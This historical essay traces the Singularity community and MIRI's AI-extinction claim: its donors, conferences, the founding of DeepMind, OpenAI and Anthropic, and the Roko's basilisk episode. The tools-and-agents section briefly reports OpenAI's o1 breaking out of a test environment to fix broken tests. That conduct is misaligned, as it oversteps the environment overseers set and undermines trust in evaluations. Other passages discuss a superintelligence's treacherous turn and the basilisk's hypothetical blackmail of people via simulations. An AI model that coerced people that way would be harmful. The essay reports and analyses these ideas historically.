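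He had also become less insistent on feedback. Reading history, he found more people than he expected who had been right about important things mainly by reasoning. His favourite example was Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who argued for equal rights for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts long before either was popular. Such examples show that this kind of reasoning sometimes works, but not how often, because people who reasoned just as boldly and were wrong are less likely to be remembered. Karnofsky knew about this problem but did not think it explained everything he had found.

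Karnofsky called the problem of giving AI the right values a real risk, but he had not adopted the claim that AGI would kill humanity, and neither document gives a probability that it will. He still had complaints about effective altruists, whose movement by then overlapped heavily with the Singularity community. He thought many of them undervalued feedback, and that only some investigated an argument thoroughly before acting on it. He had unspecified concerns about particular people and organisations, and thought it was too early to say how much they had achieved. He added that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

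### A persuaded critic and a reformed institute

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had changed his mind because of new friends. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford before joining Open Philanthropy and was much closer to the community. Karnofsky thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part. He may be right, but people are not good at judging how much their friends have influenced them.

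Karnofsky had never been a complete outsider. He had known Vassar and Carl Shulman since about 2007 and had attended the institute's conference in 2011. Commenters on a draft of his review included Beckstead and Amodei, as well as two other critics, Kruel and Sinick. Muehlhauser, who had answered the review for the institute, later worked for Karnofsky. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes Muehlhauser as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. By 2016, Karnofsky's opinion could not serve as an independent check on the community's, though none of this proves that he was wrong to change his mind.

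Still, friendship does not fully explain Karnofsky's change of mind. Russell's agreement and the rise of deep learning were public events that would have posed problems for his 2012 position whoever he lived with. He also set out his earlier reasoning in detail, so readers could judge whether he was right to abandon it.

The community deserves some credit too. LessWrong's readers gave Karnofsky's long attack on their favourite charity a score of 329, and the charity's director agreed with much of it. The institute learned from Karnofsky mainly about how to run a charity. It changed its management a great deal, but Yudkowsky conceded almost nothing about tool AI or Friendly AI. Karnofsky later moved a long way towards the institute's views on AI.

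### Tools and agents in 2026

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". This claim looked fairly good when West (2023) returned to it in April 2023, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*. Chatbots could by then discuss nearly any subject and write working programs, but they mostly did nothing until asked. Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think, but the chatbots had gained a great deal of general ability by learning to predict text, with no obvious goals of that kind.

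That period was short. By late 2026, people widely used AI agents that write and run programs, operate other software and work for long stretches without asking for approval. Karnofsky was right that calculation and action can be separate, since the same model can suggest a command or, with extra software, carry it out. But a tool therefore gives little lasting protection, because somebody else can add that software.

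People have strong reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that AIs confined to calculation would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post, argued that when somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may well be to let the AI do the work, because it is one of the most effective resources they have. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, written to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories make their AIs act as agents because users want it.

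Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power, but he imagined a programmer who ignored conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed. Instead, companies sold agents to ordinary customers who wanted work done. He was also wrong to expect a clear view into the AI's reasoning, and Yudkowsky had warned him of this.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further and argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not anyone intends it. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This shows initiative that a route planner lacks, but it is weak evidence of the lasting goals that Omohundro's argument assumes, because an agent can act on somebody's behalf without wanting anything after the job is over.

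Karnofsky's preference for experiment has held up better than his confidence in tool AI. Companies develop agents by building them, testing them and correcting what goes wrong, not by proving them safe in advance. That has been good enough for agents that people can still switch off. Karnofsky also wrote that if people raced to build agents, the right response would be security measures to prevent the launch of unsafe agents, rather than more theory about Friendliness. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares now want is a far more drastic version of the same idea.

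## How the claim reached donors, universities and AI laboratories

The institute's warning had been spreading beyond the forums for about ten years by the time Karnofsky changed his mind. It spread mainly through a few wealthy donors, an annual conference and two university centres. Several of the people involved accepted only part of what Yudkowsky believed.

### The donors

Thiel was the first large donor. In December 2005 he offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts from others to the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, other donors gave enough within two months to receive the full match, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. The institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area a year earlier, which made it much easier to meet investors like him.

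Jaan Tallinn followed in December 2010, when he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute of up to $125,000. He seems to have become worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind, although Fortune (2020) reported that his experience as an early investor there first made him fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. DeepMind officially began on 15 November 2010, and Tallinn was already raising money for the institute five weeks later. In a comment quoted in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he says that his fund missed DeepMind's first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

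Open Philanthropy eventually gave far more than either man. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists these lifetime totals as of April 2026:

| Donor | Total given to MIRI |
|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money | $3,372,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |

According to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the institute's revenue rose from $0.91 million in 2010 to $1.66 million in 2015 and $5.94 million in 2017, when a boom in cryptocurrency made some of its supporters rich. That October, Open Philanthropy also granted it $3.75 million over three years, as described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former housemate, investigated the grant. *Timeline of AI safety*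 gives two of the reasons for it: an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's papers very favourably, and Open Philanthropy was by then funding enough other groups that the grant would not look like an "outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach".

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI and $5.6 million to a new centre for AI safety at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. In March 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's staff had come to take the danger seriously but had not concluded that MIRI was the best place to deal with it.

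### The Summits and DeepMind's first money

The institute, Thiel and Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 and held the first at Stanford University that May. Bostrom spoke there about AI and existential risk. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the conference regularly drew more than 800 people, but extinction was a minor part of the programme. The 2010 talks covered mice that regrow tissue, the future of energy and the brains of machines and animals, and only one of about twenty titles mentioned Friendly AI.

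One of the speakers that year was Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer from London with a doctorate in neuroscience. He wanted to build AGI by imitating how the brain processes information. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that his real aim was to get a minute with Thiel, who was funding the conference. Hassabis's opening slide carried the logo of DeepMind, a company nobody had mentioned in public before.

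Business Insider, citing a New York Times report, says that Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and about why bishops and knights are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel invited him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, to come back the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the sum as £1.4 million, roughly the same at the exchange rate then, out of £2 million that the company raised.

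Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. His investment in DeepMind came about through the community's conference, but the extinction claim probably had little influence on it.

Legg had won a $10,000 Canadian prize from the Singularity Institute, and at the 2010 Summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. According to The Economist's *Machine learning*, he also predicted that AI running amok would be the biggest existential risk of the century. He built AI anyway, which was consistent with his 2008 objection that a project that waited for a full theory of safety would probably finish second.

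Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. The founders asked for an ethics board, and Hodson reports that the two companies signed a contract giving the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. His source for this was anonymous, and the members' names were never made public, so outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. Still, the terms of a corporate acquisition now addressed a worry familiar from SL4. Hodson also puts the early investors' return at 5,000 per cent. If that is right, Thiel made well over fifty times as much from DeepMind as his foundation ever gave to the institute.

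### Essays, a boy wizard and workshops

Yudkowsky had hoped since 2003 that a book about rationality would attract the very able programmers he needed. The Sequences partly served that purpose. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, the institute called LessWrong a key place for recruiting and wrote that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

His novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, appeared between February 2010 and March 2015 and reached people who would never have started with essays on probability. In it, Harry grows up with a scientist for a stepfather and investigates magic by experiment. Timelines records that several of the institute's larger donors first encountered the institute through the story.

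The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had split off from the institute by the end of 2012, taught similar habits of thought in residential workshops. Most of its teaching had no direct connection with AI, but in December 2016 its president, Anna Salamon, announced a new focus on AI safety. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, started the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017 to support AI safety researchers. Tallinn gave the Initiative's grants programme about $5 million that December, and according to MIRI's list of donors, $1.1 million eventually reached MIRI through the Initiative.

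The same list includes Victoria Krakovna, who gave $33,104. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute and later joined DeepMind as a safety researcher. Cases like hers show how people moved from the community into the laboratories, but nobody seems to have counted the workshop guests and readers of the Harry Potter fan fiction who were not persuaded.

Zack Davis, a long-standing member, tried to explain why Yudkowsky's ideas took hold in Silicon Valley when Kurzweil's did not. In emails to the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, published as part of Davis (2025), he argued that people who already spoke the language of science found the philosophy in the Sequences credible, whereas promises of immortality and nanotechnology sounded to them like religion. This explanation fits the readers who arrived after 2009, but not Thiel, who started giving before Yudkowsky had written any of the Sequences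 and who helped Kurzweil found the Summit.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He was a professional philosopher who published in journals and with university presses, so he could present the argument to academics who would not have read LessWrong. His institute studied many dangers besides AI. Tallinn was a prominent donor to the institute, and Open Philanthropy gave it $2 million in March 2017. Oxford closed it in April 2024.

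Tallinn was more directly involved in the Cambridge centre. In a 2013 essay for the New York Times, the philosopher Huw Price recalled sharing a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price had just taken up a chair at Cambridge, and he introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a book about threats to civilisation. The three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

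*Timeline of AI safety* dates the centre's launch to July 2013, but the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) links to a CNET article about it from 26 November 2012, headed "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk". The founders probably announced the centre in 2012 and opened it the next year.

The argument also reached computer science departments through a textbook. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. Norvig had already spoken at the 2007 Summit. Students around the world used the book, so by 2010 many of them could have read about the idea without visiting the community's websites.

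Some academics developed similar worries independently. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers specified badly. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of AGI at some length in a 2004 book, and MIRI later judged that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had apparently not influenced his analysis.

### Giving up the word "Singularity"

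When the institute sold its name and its conference in December 2012, Muehlhauser explained in a Singularity University press release (2012) that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. In its newsletter, the institute told supporters that it had spent twelve years mainly building a movement and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". This account simplified the history of the institute, which was founded to build an AI itself.

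Neither side announced the price. The institute's tax returns show no income from sales of assets in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but these figures may include other sales. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The sale also cost the institute income from services, presumably mostly Summit tickets, which made up 30 per cent of revenue in 2011 and almost disappeared in 2013.

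MIRI chose its new name partly on the basis of market research. According to MIRI (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". It listed the dull names of successful laboratories as models, and said it was an advantage that "MIRI" explains so little.

The Summit soon faded away under its new owner. Effective altruists started their own conference, EA Global. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the institute's last Summits, organised it in some years. The speakers on AI risk at EA Global in August 2015 included Bostrom, Russell and Elon Musk. Six years earlier, a similar event would have had "Singularity" in its name and a session on life extension.

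### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian overtones. He considered several routes to superintelligence, including brain copying and genetic selection, and thought machines would probably reach it first and the last stage would probably be fast. Much of the book is about what he called the control problem. He examined ways of confining a superintelligence or limiting its abilities, found weaknesses in all of them, and concluded that its makers would have to give it the right goals.

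Musk recommended the book that August, and in October he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that advanced AI could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, and many AI researchers found the publicity irritating or feared it would endanger their funding. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes the resulting standoff, in which people who worried about AI and people who built it hardly spoke to one another, so each group could go on thinking the other was crazy or reckless.

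The Future of Life Institute tried to end this by inviting both groups to a meeting in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, Krakovna, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the institute the previous spring, and Tallinn and Tegmark had both spoken at the 2011 Summit. The guests included Hassabis and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on one side and Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Musk on the other. Soares later called the meeting the turning point when leading academics began to pay attention.

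An open letter published that month called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Norvig, Hawking and Musk signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. Musk gave $10 million for such research, and the Future of Life Institute announced the first grants on 1 July. Open Philanthropy, impressed by the projects chosen, added $1.2 million. For the first time, an AI researcher at an ordinary university could get money to work on safety without any involvement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

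### What changed in the claim

The claim that AI researchers signed in 2015 was much weaker than the one that Yudkowsky had defended on Overcoming Bias.

| On the forums | In the respectable versions of 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Most possible goals are indifferent to people | Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" |
| Omohundro's "drives" towards resources and survival | Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" |
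| Friendly AI | "Robust and beneficial" AI, or AI "aligned" with human values |
| A hard takeoff | Likely, according to Bostrom; absent from the open letter |
| Extinction by default | Asked as a question by Bostrom; "potential pitfalls" in the open letter |

The first two ideas survived almost intact under new names. The letter leaves out the takeoff and the default outcome, which turn a possible disaster into a probable one. People could sign it whether they expected AI to progress slowly and end well or expected everyone to die.

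The institute had begun softening its own wording earlier. In its 2012 newsletter, it told donors that AI was an existential risk, and that within the next hundred years a machine might "threaten to displace human civilization" as a side effect of using resources that people need. It did not say this was likely. But Muehlhauser had told Goertzel earlier that year that the stronger belief was common among the staff.

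From 2007 to 2009 the purpose stated in the institute's tax returns still began with developing a "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, although its publications had turned to reducing risk. In 2013 the institute changed the purpose to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It moved building such an intelligence to the end of a list of activities, to be done "as necessary".

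In 2016 Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, gave one of the best short versions of the academic claim in a reply to a critic who thought that experts were not worried. They located the risk in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of using an optimization process more intelligent than the people who gave it its objectives. "Optimization process" was Yudkowsky's term, but Russell and Dafoe credited the problem to Wiener. Yudkowsky was certain that there would be no second chance, whereas they treated irreversibility as a possibility to guard against.

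In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or hide a mess instead of removing it. They wrote that such accidents could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios. Many machine-learning researchers could start work on these problems right away, unlike the problem of proving that a superintelligence would keep its goals. But a method that stops a robot from breaking vases may not prevent Bostrom's treacherous turn, which was much closer to what had frightened people on the forums.

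Leaving out the strongest premises was partly honest, because many of the new supporters did not believe them, and partly a matter of manners. Vassar, the institute's president until 2012, said of the community in a conversation recorded in Davis, "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable." This is unfair to Bostrom and Russell, who made the argument clearer. The criticism applies better to the people who signed statements about safety and carried on as before.

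### Did the community start the race it feared?

Some observers think the warnings sped up the development of AGI. Gregory argues in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted to stop his work, so his claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is weak evidence, but he was in a position to know what led to OpenAI's founding.

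Records from OpenAI's founding support his account of the role fear played. On 25 February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

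Altman accepted half of the community's argument, that whoever built AGI might decide everyone's future, and concluded that the right people should build it first. Yudkowsky had reasoned much the same way until about 2002. The other half of the argument was that nobody knew how to control such a machine, and someone who accepted that too would have had little reason to prefer one builder to another. The softened claim may therefore have encouraged the race to build AGI more than the original would have, although very wealthy people were also much less likely to accept the original.

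It is harder to say how much DeepMind depended on Thiel. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since long before they met. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, remembers that at 20 he already had a plan for what to do before going into AI. Hodson's account of the following years, in which Hassabis ran a games company and then studied the brain, fits this. Without Thiel, he would surely have looked for money elsewhere. But he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, who then supplied 70 per cent of the first £2 million. Few others in 2010 would have funded a company whose product was AGI, and without Thiel DeepMind might have started later or with a more modest aim.

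The community contributed very little to the technology. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto, one of them Sutskever, showed in 2012 that a large neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Google had started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. Larry Page, whose father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Faster chips and the commercial value of speech recognition, translation and advertising would have attracted investment even if nobody had written about AI on LessWrong.

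Even without the Singularity community, large companies would almost certainly have competed to build powerful AI. The community probably affected who competed, how early they named AGI as the goal, and how much they talked about safety. It may have shifted the timing by a few years, but that is a guess, because nobody can test what would have happened without the Summits. Each new laboratory also made the next more likely. OpenAI began as a response to Google's ownership of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

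Anthropic's founders had the longest documented contact with the community. Dario Amodei was on the first telephone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute in May 2011. Olah appeared at the 2012 Summit as one of the young people whom Thiel was paying to skip university. Christiano, who did not join the company but had worked with Amodei at OpenAI, attended the institute's mathematics workshop a month later. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* therefore had some link to the institute by the end of 2012. These links do not establish that they agreed with it, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". But in 2021 Tallinn, who has also helped to fund MIRI, led the first big funding round, of $124 million, for Anthropic, one of the companies MIRI wants governments to stop.

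## Roko's basilisk and the comparison with religion

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong member who posted as Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known about existential risk but had not given all they could to reduce it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for just over five years. The ban helped make "Roko's basilisk" probably the most famous thing about LessWrong, and it revived an older complaint that the Singularity community was a religion.

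### Roko's argument

Roko was a prolific and respected member who was then an intern at the Singularity Institute. His post concerned the kind of Friendly AI Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004, one that would act on what a wiser humanity would want. RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, reconstructs his reasoning in *Roko's basilisk*. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might save most of them, so it would want to have existed as early as possible. It could not change the past, but if people in 2010 expected it to punish those who held back, some would give more and it would arrive sooner.

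Roko therefore saw an "ominous possibility" that the AI would punish donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income. People who ignored the subject would be safe, because the threat could not have influenced them. Those who had thought about the threat itself would be in the most danger, which is why the idea is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

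Roko did not want anyone to build this AI. A commenter pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring the institute a mob with pitchforks than donations, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to choose a goal for its AI that ruled out such threats. But he also offered donors a way to protect themselves. According to an interpretation of quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky favoured, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. A donor who bought a lottery ticket and firmly intended to give away the winnings would therefore win and do so in some branch, which would satisfy the AI. When a reader asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure".

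### A threat from the future

An AI that does not exist yet cannot tell anyone what it wants. Roko found a way around this problem in Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. That work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
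|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get $0, they get $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, they get $0 | $1 each |

Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, it will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks much better. Yudkowsky designed his "timeless decision theory" to cooperate in cases like this. The players do not have to communicate or even live at the same time, as long as each can accurately predict how the other decides.

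LessWrong's own wiki article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, explains how this might make blackmail possible. In its example, Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. If Alice can read Bob's program and sees that he will hurt her unless she leaves him a large sum of money, what Bob will do later affects what she does today. Since Alice may be dead by then, Bob might have to punish a simulation of her. The threat would work only if he could reconstruct her accurately from whatever traces she had left, and if she cared about the simulation as much as about herself.

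According to causal decision theory, Bob has no reason to go through with hurting Alice once she has made her choice, because it would use up resources and change nothing. Under Yudkowsky's theory he might still have a reason, because agents who follow it may keep a bargain even after they have got what they wanted from it.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody today can tell whether the AI would carry out its threat or merely prefer people to believe that it would, which would take fewer resources. Unlike Alice, who can read Bob's program, people today cannot read the program of a superintelligence that has not been designed. In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be open to this kind of blackmail even if they were trying.

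People can also remove the motive for blackmail by refusing to give in. Suppose the AI gains 100 units if a victim helps it and loses 1 unit if it carries out the punishment. Threatening someone who gives in gains it 100 units. If the person never gives in, the AI gains nothing by dropping the threat and loses 1 unit by carrying it out. Yudkowsky has applied a similar idea to bargaining. If two people are splitting $10 and one insists on $6, the other can agree with a probability slightly below five-sixths. Insisting on $6 then earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split.

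This defence is incomplete, because nobody has proved that theories like Yudkowsky's are immune to blackmail, and one member admitted in December 2010 that he did not know how to distinguish blackmail formally from other bargaining. But the basilisk fails even without such a proof, because for every imaginable AI that punishes people who did not help it, there is another that punishes people who did, and no reason to fear one more than the other. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, since there could be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Roko accepted the comparison in 2020.

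### The deletion and the explanation

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, largely in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because enough detail would give them a motive. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a reason to follow through on the blackmail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough detail to give them one. In his deletion notice, he added that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he considered a sufficient reason to delete it even if everything in it was false.

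In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's AI would torture anyone. He was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. Yudkowsky feared that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because reading about any variant could not benefit anyone. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

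The older record mostly supports this explanation, though it deserves some suspicion because it came four years after the event. Yudkowsky apparently called Roko's post "in fact, wrong" in *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong discussion from December 2010, long before the press took an interest. But he took the general danger seriously. In July he had told readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things". Anyone who saw only that statement could easily conclude that he believed the whole argument.

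The moderators kept removing discussions of the subject, including refutations, so worried readers had trouble finding the arguments that might have reassured them. One member wondered why everybody was ignoring his comment, then discovered that it was gone. A user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers after every deletion, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make the end of the world very slightly more likely. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, another member retorted that this killed about 6,790 people on average, roughly the expected number of deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then alive. The protester's post ended with a score of −75, and Yudkowsky did not change the policy.

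### Who was frightened

Roko had written that one person at the institute was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. That person later sent a clarification to a LessWrong member, who published it. The person wrote that they had been a visiting fellow in 2009 and 2010 and had sometimes felt anxious about ideas of this general sort, but not about the basilisk in particular. The anxiety had faded, and they had never had anything they would call a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia nevertheless stated for a time that, according to Yudkowsky, the post had given some readers nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three references for this claim and found that none supported it.

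The idea still upset more than one person. Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong, and later wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the basilisk. He put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed LessWrong readers, some of whom knew the idea was silly but could not stop worrying about it. The editors added a section of advice for them.

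The best figures come from a 2016 survey that asked people connected with LessWrong whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,275 | 79.4% |
| At some point, but the respondent worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| At some point | 142 | 8.8% |

The respondents were volunteers, and "any sort of anxiety" includes brief unease. The figures are much more consistent with a worried minority than with a general panic.

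### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor described an idea so horrible that LessWrong's leaders had to censor it, adding, "Yes they really do believe that." The ban kept members from answering on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a member recalls that RationalWiki also ranked high in Google's results, where journalists writing about LessWrong found it.

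Retellings often reversed Roko's conclusion. RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as an argument for giving money to the cause, and Business Insider concluded that people should help the robots. Rob Bensinger objected in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, published in October 2015, when the ban ended. He pointed out that nobody had produced an example of anyone using the argument to raise money. Bensinger was right about that and about Roko's conclusion, though the lottery scheme shows that Roko thought the threat had some force.

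In July 2014 the magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". David Auerbach's article described LessWrong's members as "freaked out" but did not establish how many of them believed it. The webcomic xkcd joked about it later that year. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post by an outsider, treats it as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong and says it is unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

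### Belief, deference or a bad decision

Most members who commented on Roko's argument rejected it, so the episode is poor evidence that the community believed in the basilisk. It is better evidence that Yudkowsky and some others thought such an idea might be dangerous to know. Most people would find that belief odd, and it came from theories that Yudkowsky had developed and promoted on the site.

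Some members also deferred to Yudkowsky. One was willing to take his word that the post was dangerous, because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI. Another argued that a public discussion would defeat its own purpose, since anyone who understands why an idea is dangerous already knows the idea. That may be true, but a moderator could defend almost any deletion the same way, and readers could not check.

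Others argued with him in public for months. One complained that people could excuse anything, even punching a man in the face, by saying that it lowered the chance of an AI going wrong, and asked what would stop believers from killing a million people if they estimated that this would lower the risk. Another doubted that anybody could work out whether deleting the post raised or lowered the risk, because the deletion also made the community look like "paranoid nutjobs" and made its work harder. People who thought their leader infallible would not have responded this way. But their objections had little effect, since the ban stayed in place for another five years.

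Yudkowsky's ban on the topic seems to have been a bad decision that he made in anger and stuck to for far too long. A member close to the institute, who had shared housing with Roko in Oxford, thought the motive was benign but the ban was clearly a mistake, since more people had read the argument than would have otherwise. He also offered to bet $500 against $50 that the moderators would not ban another topic in the next 20 months.

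Censorship doesn't always backfire, but people don't hear about the cases in which it works. One of Bensinger's readers pointed to a large technology forum on Reddit, where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky might have got away with deleting Roko's post quietly, but he first shouted at Roko publicly, which made the post look worth finding.

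None of this has much to do with the extinction claim. The basilisk is about an AI whose builders succeeded in giving it humane goals. A person can think the basilisk is nonsense and still expect an AI made by less careful builders to kill everyone.

### Salvation and the end of the world

RationalWiki's article suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" throughout. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, had been making a fuller version of this comparison on his blog since at least 2007. He thought that what he called "superlative" futurism, which promised superintelligence, greatly extended lives and unlimited abundance, echoed God's traditional attributes of omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness. He drew on what transhumanists wrote online, and some of them came to his blog to argue.

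One of these visitors, who posted as Utilitarian, summarised Carrico's case in ten points. The religious ones were that Singularitarians believed in an end of the world, superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. Carrico also thought that transhumanists neglected politics, gave too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists, and underestimated how much of the work ordinary companies, universities and governments would do. Utilitarian agreed with much of this. The non-religious criticisms are more useful because events can test them. The point about institutions has held up well, since large companies built the most capable AIs.

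Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most systematic comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. He also spent time with roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and with users of the virtual world Second Life. In both sets of writings he found people who felt alienated from the present world, expected a perfect new one, and hoped to enter it in better bodies. For Moravec, this meant copying human minds into machines. The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil better than it fits the extinction claim, under which nobody reaches a new world by default. But Yudkowsky's circle also hoped for a kind of heaven, in which a Friendly AI would end ageing and death.

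*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a 2018 paper by the anthropologist Beth Singler, treats the basilisk as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not consider themselves religious. Her material included blog posts and a Reddit thread about how to defeat the basilisk. These sources are useful for studying how people told the story, but they can't establish how many believed it, because people who dismissed it had little reason to write about it.

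Together, these writers and the community's other critics point to five main resemblances, and each has its limits.

| In religion | In the Singularity community | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The end times | The Singularity | The outcome depends on what people do |
| Salvation | A Friendly AI | It would help people whether or not they believed in it |
| The elect | The few who understand the danger | They wanted cleverer outsiders to take over |
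| A prophet | Yudkowsky | Members argued with him, and he had rivals such as Kurzweil |
| Hell | The basilisk | Most members rejected it |

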